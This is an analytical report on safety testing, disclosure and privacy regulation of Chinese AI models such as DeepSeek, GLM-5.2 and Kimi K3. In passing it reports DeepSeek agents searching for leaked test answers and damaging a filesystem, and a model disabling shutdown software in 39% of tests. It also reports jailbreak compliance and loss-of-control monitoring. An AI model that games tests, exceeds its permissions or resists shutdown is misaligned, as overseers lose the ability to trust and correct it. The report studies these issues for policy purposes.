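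CAISI and UK AISI both put GLM-5.2's hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6, at least on short tasks. Irregular, a private company, reached a similar conclusion in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, though it found GLM-5.2 less reliable. UK AISI's agreement with CAISI won't satisfy every critic, because Britain is an American ally. But Just Security argues that regular joint tests would at least make it harder for Beijing to dismiss the findings as protectionism.

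A more serious objection is that CAISI's GLM-5.2 safeguard tests ran American models with their companies' external filters on, and Chinese models without any. CAISI chose this setup because people who host the Chinese models themselves would get them without filters. The comparison is the right one for a company choosing between Claude's API and a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2. But it can't show which developer trained its model to refuse more reliably, because some of the difference comes from the filters.

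### Chinese evaluators

Testing by Chinese organisations could answer the political objection, but only if they name the models. CAICT, for example, mostly anonymised its results from July 2025. Of the 15 models, two came from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Zhipu, according to ChinAI, and two of the 15 were high risk. From those totals alone, the share of high-risk models could be anywhere from 0% to 100% for DeepSeek, up to 50% for Zhipu and up to 22% for Alibaba.

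ChinAI's *Abandoned?* found that CAICT updated its tests every quarter but did not publicly attribute scores to companies. Anonymity may make companies more willing to take part, and a lab that learns its own score can fix the problem. But customers can't tell which models to avoid, and outsiders can't check whether the next version improved. CAICT does sometimes name a model, as when it and the financial technology company Ant Group reported that 6% of R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. That figure is hard to compare with Western results without knowing what counts as sensitive.

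The other two Chinese safety benchmarks in *Abandoned?* had gone without updates for well over a year by the summer of 2025.

Concordia AI's monitoring is easier to use. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes a platform that tracks 15 developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic, in four areas: cyberattack, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. However, Concordia also works with companies it monitors. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia's assessment of V4-Pro-0813, and Z.ai staff helped write Concordia's open-weight framework.

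Chinese academics also name specific models. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL* (Ma et al., 2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3-VL in its title alongside American rivals.

### What outsiders can't recover

In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI listed its own findings alongside whatever Z.ai had reported. It recorded that Z.ai had reported nothing on cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards. CAISI could measure how often the model refused, but could not tell whether Z.ai knew the refusal rate before release. Someone deciding whether to trust the lab's next model would want to know whether it had found the weakness and released the model anyway, or had never tested for it.

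Outside tests also can't show what data a model was trained on. Researchers at Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 less than seven weeks before GLM-5.2 came out, which left little time to collect Opus's answers and train on them. The Decoder suggests that K3's weakness at hacking fits the claim that Moonshot distilled it from Claude, because Anthropic's filters would have blocked the most useful cyber answers. The weakness could equally come from Moonshot giving K3 less practice at writing exploits. The test scores fit both explanations, and only Moonshot's training records could settle the question.

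Testers also can't learn from the weights what happened inside the company. Nobody could have learned from V4's parameters that DeepSeek's agents had searched for leaked answers and damaged a filesystem. The weights also don't show who approved a release, what results they saw or what would have changed their minds. After Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, outsiders could test the released model, but not the earlier version that Z.ai had thought needed more work.

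### Why timing matters

The developer of a closed model can still add a filter, ban users or withdraw the model after a bad test result. UK AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights. The table shows how long some outside results took.

| Model | Weights public | Outside result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | CAISI, 30 September 2025 | Eight months |
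| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | CAISI, 1 May 2026, on capability | About a week |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | Struppek and colleagues, 11 May 2026, on safeguards | Under three weeks |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | CAISI, 17 July 2026 | 31 days |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI, 23 July 2026 | Four days before release |

Some of the delay is administrative. CAISI (2026) completed its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and published it nine days later. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release. That would help companies that haven't yet installed the model, but it would come too late to influence a lab that posts its weights on launch day.

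Fast results also tend to come from automated tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes two other ways to study misuse: attacks by human experts, and trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't. The trials give more direct evidence of whether a model would help someone do harm, but testers need time to recruit and train participants. A developer can run such a trial before releasing the model.

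*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tying the degree of openness to demonstrated safety, which would put testing before release. The release of K3 came closer to that order than most, because Moonshot offered the model as a service for eleven days before publishing the weights. The two institutes ran a limited set of cyber tests in the first week and found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits. Moonshot published the weights four days later.

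## Privacy and data-handling disclosures of Chinese AI apps abroad

Outsiders can download a model and test its answers, but this doesn't show them what the developer does with the questions people type into its app. They have to rely on the company's privacy policy and the findings of any regulator that has demanded more information. Most of the evidence concerns DeepSeek. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) describes how, within a month of R1's release, authorities in about a dozen countries had questioned the company, opened an investigation or warned the public.

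### The app, the API and the downloaded weights

How much DeepSeek learns about a user depends on how that person runs the model.

- App or website: prompts, uploaded files and details of the device go to DeepSeek, and its privacy policy covers them.
- API: prompts also go to DeepSeek, but through software that another company wrote. In its current policy, DeepSeek (2026) excludes the users of such software and leaves it to the other company to tell them what happens to their data. Someone using a homework app built on DeepSeek's API therefore needs the homework app's policy.
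- Downloaded weights: nothing goes to DeepSeek, as BGR explained when R1 came out. If a cloud company hosts the weights, that company receives the prompts and its policy is the one to read.

In *Does DeepSeek Train on API Data?*, the blogger cncsmonster compares DeepSeek's terms for its app with those for its API. The app terms allow training on what users type, with a right to opt out, while the API terms don't mention training. This is one blogger's reading, and the omission isn't a promise not to train, so a business should ask DeepSeek for a written commitment before sending anything confidential. OpenAI also treats its API separately. Its *EU privacy policy* excludes data it processes for API customers, which their contracts cover instead.

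### What DeepSeek's privacy policy discloses

DeepSeek's current privacy policy dates from 10 February 2026 and was still on the company's website in late November.

- Collection: account details, prompts, IP addresses, device identifiers, location and cookies. DeepSeek asks people not to enter sensitive information, such as facts about their health or religion. Many will anyway.
- Storage: in China, for as long as the user has an account, and longer if DeepSeek needs the data for purposes such as improving its services. The policy sets no fixed limit.
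- Recipients: service providers, other companies in DeepSeek's group, the parties to a merger or sale, and police, public authorities or copyright holders when DeepSeek believes in good faith that it needs to share the data.
- Training: yes, by default.
- Objections: by email to DeepSeek or, in the EU and Britain, to a representative there. Users can delete their chat history themselves.

The table compares the policy DeepSeek issued in May 2024 (DeepSeek, 2024) with the one it issued on 14 February 2025 (DeepSeek, 2025), two weeks after Italy blocked the service. The differences show what DeepSeek changed under pressure.

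| | May 2024 | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | China | China | China |
| Terms for European users | None | A legal basis for each use of data | The same, plus a representative in the EU and Britain |
| Europeans' data used for training and improvement | No list | Prompts, messages to support, device and log data | All of these, plus account data, location and cookies |
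| Work that group companies do with the data | Includes research and development | Includes research and development | Adds "foundation model training and optimization" |
| Children | Not aimed at under-18s | Not aimed at under-14s | Not aimed at children, with no age in the main text |

DeepSeek discloses more in its 2026 policy, but the new disclosures claim wider rights over users' data. The documents don't show whether DeepSeek started using account data and location for training between the two versions, or had done so all along and only later disclosed it.

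Advertisers seem to have become less prominent as data recipients in DeepSeek's privacy policy. In January 2025, *DeepSeek* (2025), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warned companies that the policy then in force let DeepSeek share information with advertising and analytics partners. The 2026 version has no separate category for advertisers, though an advertising firm could still count as a service provider.

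Sources disagree about whether Europeans can refuse to have their chats used for training. Christakis and Raj wrote in January 2026 that DeepSeek still gave them no clear opt-out, although it had given Koreans one ten months earlier. But cncsmonster quotes DeepSeek's policy as granting a right to opt out, and Martisiute (2026), in *DeepSeek Privacy Settings Guide*, explains how to do so. DeepSeek may have added the option for Europe between the publication of these sources. The simplest check is to open an account in the country concerned and look at the settings.

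### Kimi, Qwen and a Western policy

DeepSeek's privacy disclosures don't apply to Moonshot's Kimi or Alibaba's Qwen. Both companies also serve users in China, so an assessor has to find the policy for the version offered abroad and identify the controller, the legal term for the company that decides why and how to use the data. DeepSeek names its Hangzhou company as the controller, but another Chinese group could name a subsidiary in, say, Singapore and keep the data there.

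Even if an app stores its data outside China, staff in China might still be able to access it. In May 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because employees in China had remote access to Europeans' data and the company hadn't shown that the data was adequately protected there. TikTok appealed. For Kimi and Qwen, the entry on storage should therefore cover both where the servers are and who can access them from China.

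DeepSeek's default of training on users' inputs and outputs unless they opt out is ordinary. Anthropic does the same under its *Privacy Policy*. Western companies also adjust their terms to the local regulator. According to Open Terms Archive's *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses*, Meta began using people's interactions with its AI tools to personalise advertisements and posts, with no opt-out, but excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea. DeepSeek differs mainly in the country where it keeps the data.

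### The law behind the European cases

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a company anywhere in the world if it offers a service to people in the EU. Three of its requirements come up in nearly every DeepSeek case.

Under the GDPR, a company must clearly tell people what data it collects, why, on what legal basis, who receives it and what rights they have. Failing to publish this information is a breach regardless of what the company does with the data, whereas a lab that publishes nothing about its safety testing may have broken no rule.

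A company with no office in the EU must also appoint a representative there. Luxembourg's regulator said in February 2025 that without one, people would find it "difficult, if not impossible" to exercise their rights against DeepSeek.

The rules on transfers are harder to satisfy. Personal data can go freely to a country whose protection the European Commission has formally judged adequate. For other countries, the sender needs safeguards, usually a standard contract, that keep the protection essentially equivalent to Europe's. The Commission has not made that judgment about China, and a contract between companies doesn't bind a government. Taipei Times (2025) reported that Taiwan's National Security Bureau has argued that Chinese intelligence and cybersecurity laws oblige companies to hand over user data to the authorities.

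That argument is about what the Chinese state could demand, and the European authorities didn't claim to have evidence that officials had read anyone's chats with DeepSeek. They didn't need such evidence, because the company has to show that the data is adequately protected. American companies have faced the same objection. The EU's highest court struck down two arrangements for sending data to the United States, partly because of surveillance there, and in 2023 Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion for continuing such transfers.

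DeepSeek's justification for sharing data with governments also looks weak. It cites its legal obligations and its "legitimate interests". Under the GDPR, legal obligations count only if they come from the law of the EU or a member state, so an order from a Chinese agency wouldn't qualify. Relying on legitimate interests requires weighing the company's interests against the user's rights, and the policy doesn't show how DeepSeek did this.

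#### Does typing into the app count as a transfer?

Christakis and Raj think that some regulators, especially Berlin's, applied the wrong part of the law. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, a transfer happens when an organisation subject to the GDPR passes data to another organisation outside the EU. A person who types a prompt into DeepSeek's app gives it directly to DeepSeek, with no organisation in Europe passing it on, so the transfer rules don't apply to that step. The duties on security, notice and legal basis still apply.

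This criticism is convincing only for the first step. If DeepSeek then gives the prompt to a separate company in China, that second step seems to meet the Board's definition. The Berlin commissioner referred to "Chinese data processors", so her case may be stronger than the criticism suggests.

DeepSeek's own wording has changed in its favor. In February 2025, it told Europeans that their data might reach China by "direct provision" or a transfer. A year later, it said only that it would "directly collect, process and store" the data in China. DeepSeek gives no reason for the change.

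The argument doesn't help businesses. A German company that pastes its customers' details into the app, or sends them through the API, is an organisation passing data to China and needs its own safeguards. The Dutch regulator warned in 2025 that people who upload information about others may be sending it to China without their knowledge.

### Italy's block

The Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, acted first. On 28 January 2025 it asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, for what purposes and on what legal basis, whether it stored the data in China, and whether it had trained its models on data scraped from the web. In its press release, *IA*, the Garante cited a possible risk to the data of millions of people in Italy.

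The Garante's order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), summarises DeepSeek's reply. The company said that it had not entered the Italian market and didn't plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR didn't apply to it. Officials found that the app had gone, but that the website still worked and people who had already registered could still log in. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was plainly offering its service in Italy.

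It then found that DeepSeek had:

- failed to answer the main questions
- published its privacy policy only in English, with incomplete information
- not given a legal basis for each use of data
- left people unable to exercise their rights properly as a result
- stored data in China without the safeguards that the GDPR requires, particularly on security
- appointed no EU representative.

The Garante ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. Most of its findings needed no inspection because the gaps were visible in DeepSeek's privacy policy and reply, so the Garante could act two days after asking its questions. For the same reason, the order contains little about what DeepSeek was doing with the data.

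The order dates the privacy policy 5 December 2025, ten months after the order itself. The correct year is 2024. The order also calls the restriction "definitive", meaning that it has no expiry date, even though the investigation was only beginning. The block was still in force in late January 2026, according to Christakis and Raj.

### South Korea's inspection

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found out much more, because DeepSeek cooperated.

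- 15 January 2025: DeepSeek launched in Korea with a privacy policy in Chinese and English only.
- 31 January: the commission sent its questions. DeepSeek acknowledged that it had not taken Korean law into account when it launched worldwide.
- 15 February: DeepSeek suspended new downloads on the commission's advice. Existing users kept their access.
- 17 March: it let users opt out of having their prompts used for training.
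- 28 March: it submitted a policy in Korean.
- 10 April: it stopped sending prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance.
- 24 April: the commission published its findings.
- 28 April: the app returned to the Korean stores.

The commission found that DeepSeek had sent data to four or five companies in China and the United States without consent, according to MLex's *DeepSeek urged to rectify South Korea privacy lapses over data transfers* (2025). The data included device and network details and the text of prompts. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reported that 1.5 million people may have been affected.

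DeepSeek answered that Volcano Engine was legally separate from ByteDance and that it needed the transfers to improve the app's security and design. The commission saw no need to send whole prompts and told DeepSeek to have the transferred data deleted (Korea JoongAng Daily, *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*, 2025). A security filter might plausibly use the full text of someone's question, but it's hard to see why improving the app's design would require it.

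The inspection also showed that a privacy policy can be unreliable in ways its readers can't detect. In early 2025 DeepSeek's policy listed "keystroke patterns or rhythms" among the data it collected, which alarmed many people. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese-made DeepSeek AI model records extensive online user data* reported that the company recorded keystrokes, and the state of Oregon cited the clause when it blocked the app on government systems. DeepSeek told the Korean commission that it had written the clause before deciding what to collect, and had never gathered such data. But the policy had omitted the overseas transfers, which did happen.

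DeepSeek's terms barred users under 14, but at launch the company had no way to check users' ages. It added an age check during the inspection.

It is slightly unclear how fully DeepSeek complied. Christakis and Raj write that it accepted the recommendations, which then became binding, but on the day the app returned, Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* described the acceptance as partial. The commission required a report within 60 days and planned at least two inspections a year. Their results would be the best evidence of compliance.

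A later policy database entry, Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek*, records a "finding" on 27 November 2025. The commission was probably presenting its finished case rather than ruling on a new one, since the occasion was the final round of a competition for good public administration.

### Greece and Berlin

DeepSeek had no office in the EU, so no single national authority took the lead and each could act alone. The authorities in Greece and Berlin took very different approaches.

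The Greek authority focused on DeepSeek's lack of an EU representative and ordered it on 21 May 2025 to appoint one. DeepSeek named Prighter, a firm in Vienna, a week later, and the authority closed that part of its investigation the next day. European regulators had been complaining about the lack of a representative since January.

On 6 May the Berlin commissioner asked DeepSeek to stop transferring data to China, make the transfers lawful or withdraw its apps from the German stores. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June, with the support of three other German states, she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. She used Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, which lets anyone notify a platform of illegal material. The platform has to consider the notice but doesn't have to agree with it.

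Apple and Google refused to remove the app from their German stores, where it remained in January 2026. Their refusal isn't a ruling that DeepSeek complied with the law. Christakis and Raj worry that the method leaves a difficult legal question to two private companies, which could answer it differently from one country to the next.

### Italy's other case, on false answers

Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a separate case against DeepSeek in June 2025, alleging that the company didn't warn users clearly or prominently enough that its chatbot could invent information. In January 2026 the authority announced that it had closed the case after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings. Closing a case this way involves no fine and no finding that the company broke the law.

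Before the case began, DeepSeek had warned users in its February 2025 privacy policy not to rely on the factual accuracy of its output. The problem was the warning's placement, since few people read a privacy policy before asking a chatbot about their medication.

DeepSeek told one Italian authority that it was not in the Italian market. A year later, it was negotiating with another over how to warn its users in Italy.

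### What cooperation changed

| Authority | DeepSeek's response | Change in disclosure or practice | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, privacy | Denied that EU law applied | European terms two weeks later | Block in force, January 2026 |
| South Korea | Cooperated | Korean policy, training opt-out, age check, no more prompts to Volcano Engine | App back since April 2025, with inspections planned |
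| Greece | Complied in a week | EU representative | That part closed, May 2025 |
| Berlin | Did not comply | None that DeepSeek has linked to the case | App in German stores, January 2026 |
| Italy, competition | Made commitments | Clearer warnings about false answers | Closed, January 2026 |

Christakis and Raj attribute the difference between Korea and Europe mainly to enforcement. The Korean commission had once ordered a company to destroy an AI model built on unlawfully obtained data, so DeepSeek had reason to take the commission seriously. Korea may also have mattered more to DeepSeek commercially. In fairness to the company, they add that it reportedly had fewer than 200 employees when regulators across the world began writing to it.

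The Greek case and the one on false answers suggest another explanation, that DeepSeek complies when a demand is specific and cheap to meet. Hiring a representative, translating a policy and rewording a warning cost very little, whereas Berlin's main demand could have required moving the servers. DeepSeek continued to store users' data in China after all of these cases, even the one in Korea, where it was most cooperative.

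Outsiders learned more when DeepSeek cooperated with regulators. Italy's order mostly lists what DeepSeek had failed to explain, while the Korean findings identify a recipient, the kind of data it received and the date the transfers stopped. The Korean documents are therefore better evidence of DeepSeek's conduct, including for users in countries whose regulators got no answers, though DeepSeek may have handled their data differently.

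### Western chatbots and the same rules

American companies have also had trouble with these authorities. The Garante restricted ChatGPT in March 2023 over poor privacy notices, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data, and weak age checks. The Garante lifted the restriction within weeks, after OpenAI improved its notices and let people object to the use of their data for training, but still fined the company €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI appealed, so the fine may have since been reduced or overturned. The Garante also blocked Replika, an American companion chatbot, in 2023 and fined its developer €5 million two years later.

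Cooperation got OpenAI back into the Italian market but didn't prevent a penalty for its earlier conduct. DeepSeek denied jurisdiction and was blocked in January 2025 without a fine. That is hardly a better result for a company that wants Italian users, though other companies may find it tolerable.

Before DeepSeek arrived, the South Korean commission had spent about five months on a preliminary inspection of six major AI services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, according to Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th*. The DeepSeek inspection followed an established procedure.

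### What the bans could not reach

Christakis and Raj conclude that regulators had no visible effect on DeepSeek's worldwide growth, citing a 960% rise in downloads of its models from Hugging Face in the nine months after R1's release. But that figure doesn't measure the regulators' effect, because it counts downloads of weights, which the privacy orders didn't restrict and which send DeepSeek no personal data. A person in Milan who moved from the app to a local copy would have added to the total, even though the switch is what the Garante wanted.

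Microsoft's market-share estimates, which they also cite, are more relevant. DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China and 43% in Russia, but very little in North America and Europe. Regulators may be partly responsible for the low shares in the West, but ChatGPT and its American rivals were already established there.

Many governments, including those of Australia, Belgium, the Czech Republic and several American states, have also banned DeepSeek from official devices. These bans differ from the privacy cases because a government that tells its own staff not to use an app is managing a security risk and doesn't have to establish that the company broke any law. Some of the bans go further than privacy could justify. In August 2025 the University of Idaho, citing requirements of the US Department of Energy, prohibited even downloaded DeepSeek weights on the department's devices. India's finance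 ministry told its staff to keep both ChatGPT and DeepSeek off office computers. However, the country's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that DeepSeek's open models could run on Indian servers once they had passed security checks, an arrangement that would allow prompts to stay in India.

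## Deciding what missing results mean

An assessor who finds no safety results for a model usually has to judge which explanation is most likely, without being able to question the lab or inspect its practices as South Korea's privacy commission could with DeepSeek. According to Arab48, SemiAnalysis warned that it had searched only certain documents for its own count, so finding no result didn't prove that a lab had run no tests.

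Missing results are still evidence, and their strength depends on how often labs that test also publish. Let *p* be the chance that a lab tested, as judged before looking, and *q* the chance that a lab that tested would have published by now. If the assessor finds nothing, the chance that the lab tested becomes

$$P(\text{tested} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}$$

Suppose *p* is 50%. If labs that test nearly always publish (*q* = 90%), finding no published result cuts the chance that the lab tested to about 9%. If they rarely publish (*q* = 20%), the chance falls only to 44%. These inputs are invented, but they show why a missing result means different things at different companies. Anthropic publishes a system card with its main models, so a missing card would be a strong sign that something had changed. Most Chinese labs publish so rarely that one more missing result hardly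 changes the estimate.

Each kind of test also needs its own estimate. A Chinese lab with a public chatbot has very probably tested it for forbidden content, because the chatbot has to pass the filing process. No Chinese rule requires the lab to test whether the chatbot would help users with biological weapons.

### Five explanations

| Explanation | More likely if | Less likely if |
|---|---|---|
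| The lab ran no tests | Staff say so, or nobody at the lab is responsible for safety | A later document gives results dated before the launch |
| It kept the results private | A former employee or a later paper describes the tests | The lab tells a regulator that it has no results |
| It gave the results only to the state | The model runs a public chatbot in China | The lab released only weights, or serves only foreign users |
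| It published late or in Chinese | The lab has done so before, or a journal is reviewing its paper | A search in Chinese a year later finds nothing |
| It thought the model too weak to need tests | The lab has a written rule that exempts weaker models | It advertises the model as equal to ones that other developers treat as dangerous |

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same release. A lab may skip the biology tests because it thinks its model is weak, but still send its content results to the authorities.

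Readers can partly check the third explanation against the public filing lists, which ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* describes. A new entry near the launch date makes a state assessment more likely. For the fourth, readers can search sources such as Chinese company websites and the certificates that, according to ChinAI, CAICT planned to issue after its 2026 assessments.

The language barrier matters less for big announcements. Chinese outlets reported a new DeepSeek risk policy on 3 December 2026, and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) covered it in English the next day. A benchmark table in an appendix might never get that coverage.

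### The case of DeepSeek-V3.2

DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report, describes methods in as much detail as the company's other reports. DeepSeek says that it spent more than 10% as much on post-training as on pre-training, and it gives the number of practice tasks for each kind of agent, including 24,667 for coding and 50,275 for search. It also compares the model with its rivals on about twenty benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and agent skills, none of which measures safety.

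The closest thing to a safety disclosure in the report is a mention of "human alignment" training, which DeepSeek combined with reasoning and agent training in a single stage. The report doesn't describe what behaviour this training rewarded. The three limitations DeepSeek acknowledges are all about ability: V3.2 knew less about the world than the best closed models, needed more tokens to match their answers and did worse on complex tasks. The word "refusal" appears only in the description of a filter that removed programming contest answers in which the model had declined to solve the problem.

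In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, published that week, Shakeel Hashim argued that skipping safety tests would be "an extremely irresponsible decision". He accepted that V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but said that at some point an open-weight model will be. Because users can easily remove such a model's guardrails and nobody can recall it, he argued, the developer has to find out whether it is dangerous before releasing it. His example was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that was found after release to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. It was eventually withdrawn, but copies still circulate.

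Hashim also wrote that DeepSeek might have run tests without sharing them, and that outsiders had "no way to know". That is right, so his closing reference to DeepSeek's "apparent negligence" is too strong. The missing results support a complaint about transparency, but a charge of negligence would also require showing that DeepSeek had not run the tests.

DeepSeek probably ran some tests on V3.2, since the model powered its public chatbot and the filing standard asks for a new assessment after every important change. DeepSeek could have decided that this update didn't count as important, but it seems more likely that it ran content tests and either gave the results only to the state or kept them in its own records.

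DeepSeek says in general terms that it does safety assessments and red-team testing. It also says that it builds special safety data for the later stages of training. These claims are weak evidence about biology or cyber attack, because DeepSeek published them about three months before V3.2, and the ones about testing would be true even if its only tests were those for the Chinese regulator.

Late publication looks less likely with each month. The outside assessment that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI covers V4-Pro-0813, not V3.2. The later paper on DeepSeek's agent platform does cover V3.2 agents, among others, so DeepSeek may have seen relevant behaviour in V3.2 and left it out of the model's report.

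#### Was it too weak to need tests?

DeepSeek has never given this as its reason, but some evidence supports it. V3.1, which DeepSeek developed into V3.2, scored 40% on the hacking exercises in Cybench, compared with 74% for GPT-5, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. DeepSeek also opens the V3.2 report by saying that closed models were pulling further ahead of open ones.

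But in the abstract of the same report, DeepSeek claims that V3.2 performs comparably to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released with extra biological safeguards as a precaution. DeepSeek also claims that an experimental variant, V3.2-Speciale, surpasses GPT-5. These claims are about reasoning. V3.2's more limited knowledge may have made it less useful to someone planning a biological attack, but only a biology test could show whether it did.

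DeepSeek also had a specific reason to test the safeguards, because two months earlier the US government's CAISI had found that V3.1 and two versions of R1 complied with nearly all of its jailbroken requests. In the V3.2 report, DeepSeek cites independent tests of how well the preceding experimental version handled long texts, but doesn't mention CAISI's findings or give a newer jailbreaking result.

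#### What DeepSeek disclosed a year later

The December 2026 policy is the best new evidence on how DeepSeek thinks about weak models. Zhidongxi's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026) describes a 12-page summary covering cyber attack, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It has three levels, which the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, sets out as follows:

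- L1: the model is less capable than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may offer it as a service and release the weights.
- L2: it equals or beats the strongest open-weight model but is below the global frontier. DeepSeek must analyse it against red lines, reduce the risks and give explicit approval. Before releasing the weights, it must also test the model without guardrails and consider a staged release.
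- L3: it is at or above the global frontier. DeepSeek keeps the weights private unless it can show, in an internal record, a sufficient margin of safety.

If this policy had applied in December 2025, V3.2 might well have been at L2. It beat both open rivals in DeepSeek's main comparison on two tests of coding agents, including SWE-bench Verified, where it scored 73.1% against 71.3% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 69.4% for MiniMax M2. That comparison is only suggestive, because the policy grades models by area of risk and the V3.2 report has no biology or cyber scores. Even L1 requires DeepSeek to compare the model with others first, which supports Hashim's view that a lab should measure a model before assuming it is harmless.

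One weakness of the L1 rule is that a single careless release by any lab raises the threshold for every lab, because the rule assumes that a model adds little danger if it is weaker than those people can already download.

Neither article says when DeepSeek began to work this way internally, so the policy can't show what happened with V3.2. An ethics committee of at least seven people, including some from DeepSeek's safety team, now supervises the policy. DeepSeek also promises a model card with every general-purpose release, so a future release without one would break a published promise. But neither article mentions a duty to put safety results in the card, and DeepSeek could leave the evidence for an L3 release unpublished.

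The fair entry for V3.2 is "tests mentioned in general terms, no result found", with the date of the search. Content tests probably took place. The only direct claim about dangerous-capability tests, that DeepSeek runs them privately, is anonymous and unconfirmed.

### Motives for detailed methods and thin safety sections

Several motives might explain why labs that publish their training equations leave out their safety tests, and some have much more evidence behind them than others.

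Remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, suggest that labs publish partly for reputation and recruitment. He told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that engineers find it rewarding when others follow their work, and that publishing gives a company cultural appeal. DeepSeek's blander official explanation is that technical reports serve as references for researchers and help the public understand the models. Openness has also earned DeepSeek outside recognition. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, ranked it first among 19 Chinese labs for the quality and number of its open contributions. Reputation explains the long method sections better than the short safety ones, since a good safety paper could also earn respect.

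The best-documented reason labs neglect dangerous-capability tests is that domestic rules target content. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports SemiAnalysis's finding that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to assess risks according to a model's capability. The rules also influence what engineers mean by safety. According to The Standard, Huawei and Zhejiang University made a "safety-focused" version of R1, apparently without DeepSeek's involvement, and Huawei advertised it as nearly 100% successful at preventing politically sensitive discussion. But the rules don't forbid labs from publishing their content results, so they can't explain why labs keep those results private.

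Export controls help explain the emphasis on efficiency. The Decoder, reporting on Stanford research, calls the use of mixture-of-experts designs a direct response to American limits on chips. A lab that has learned to do more with fewer chips has good material for a technical report. But a chip shortage is a poor excuse for having no safety results. For the six problems of an informatics olympiad, DeepSeek used V3.2-Speciale to generate 3,000 candidate solutions, 500 per problem, each up to 128,000 tokens long. By comparison, its own safety test for R1 had 1,120 questions.

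DeepSeek is a startup that reportedly had fewer than 200 employees in early 2025, so its safety team was plausibly small, though there is little public evidence on how many people worked on safety. Staff shortages can hardly explain the gaps at Alibaba or Tencent, and DeepSeek produced a substantial safety report on R1 once journal referees asked for more.

Colville argues for political caution as an explanation. He points to a decline in public information about emergencies under Xi Jinping, and expects disclosure of AI incidents to depend on decision-makers in each lab and the Chinese leadership above them. His evidence is circumstantial, since no order to withhold a safety result has become public. His explanation also fits missing incident reports better than missing benchmark results, because some unfavorable test results have come out. DeepSeek published R1's failure rate of 85.9% under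 jailbreaks, and The Straits Times reported Beijing-based Fangcun AI's finding that V4.1-Flash-1017 disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent.

The last proposed motive is that foreign customers don't ask for safety documents. TechRepublic reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by more than 1,000% between January and September 2025, and that V3.1 handled 97.5 million queries on the platform OpenRouter in its first four weeks. CAISI counted the downloads in the same report that announced the models' flaws, so they can't show how users reacted to that report, although the article describes the growth as "despite flaws". They do show that many people adopted R1 during the months when it had no safety report. It is unknown how many hospitals or banks avoided R1 for that reason, which would matter to a lab that wanted to sell to them.

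### Regulation and "complete passivity"

Mint pointed out that the state imposes many of Chinese labs' safeguards, and some people argue that the labs therefore have less need to report publicly. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index gives this view some support. According to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*, the institute found that China's binding rules on labelling and incident reporting, together with its voluntary standards, gave Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability" than Western ones on some indicators.

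Seven months later, the Future of Life Institute used the phrase "complete passivity" about Chinese companies in its summer 2026 index. The two judgments are compatible. The Institute was criticizing companies for leaving existential safety, meaning the control of highly advanced AI, entirely to government guidance, and neither labelling nor incident reporting is a strategy for that. Quoting the phrase as a verdict on all Chinese safety work, or on publishing as such, misreads it. The phrase is also a little dated for DeepSeek, whose new policy at least sets some conditions of the company's own.

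China Media Project doubts that the rules achieve even their own aims, because economic targets often override them. It cites Hello Auto, a self-driving car company whose test vehicle ran over two pedestrians in Hunan, although China already had standards for such cars. A car accident is weak evidence about AI labs, but Mint reports a closer example, in which Moonshot began reviewing its Kimi models after researchers got them to reveal how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons.

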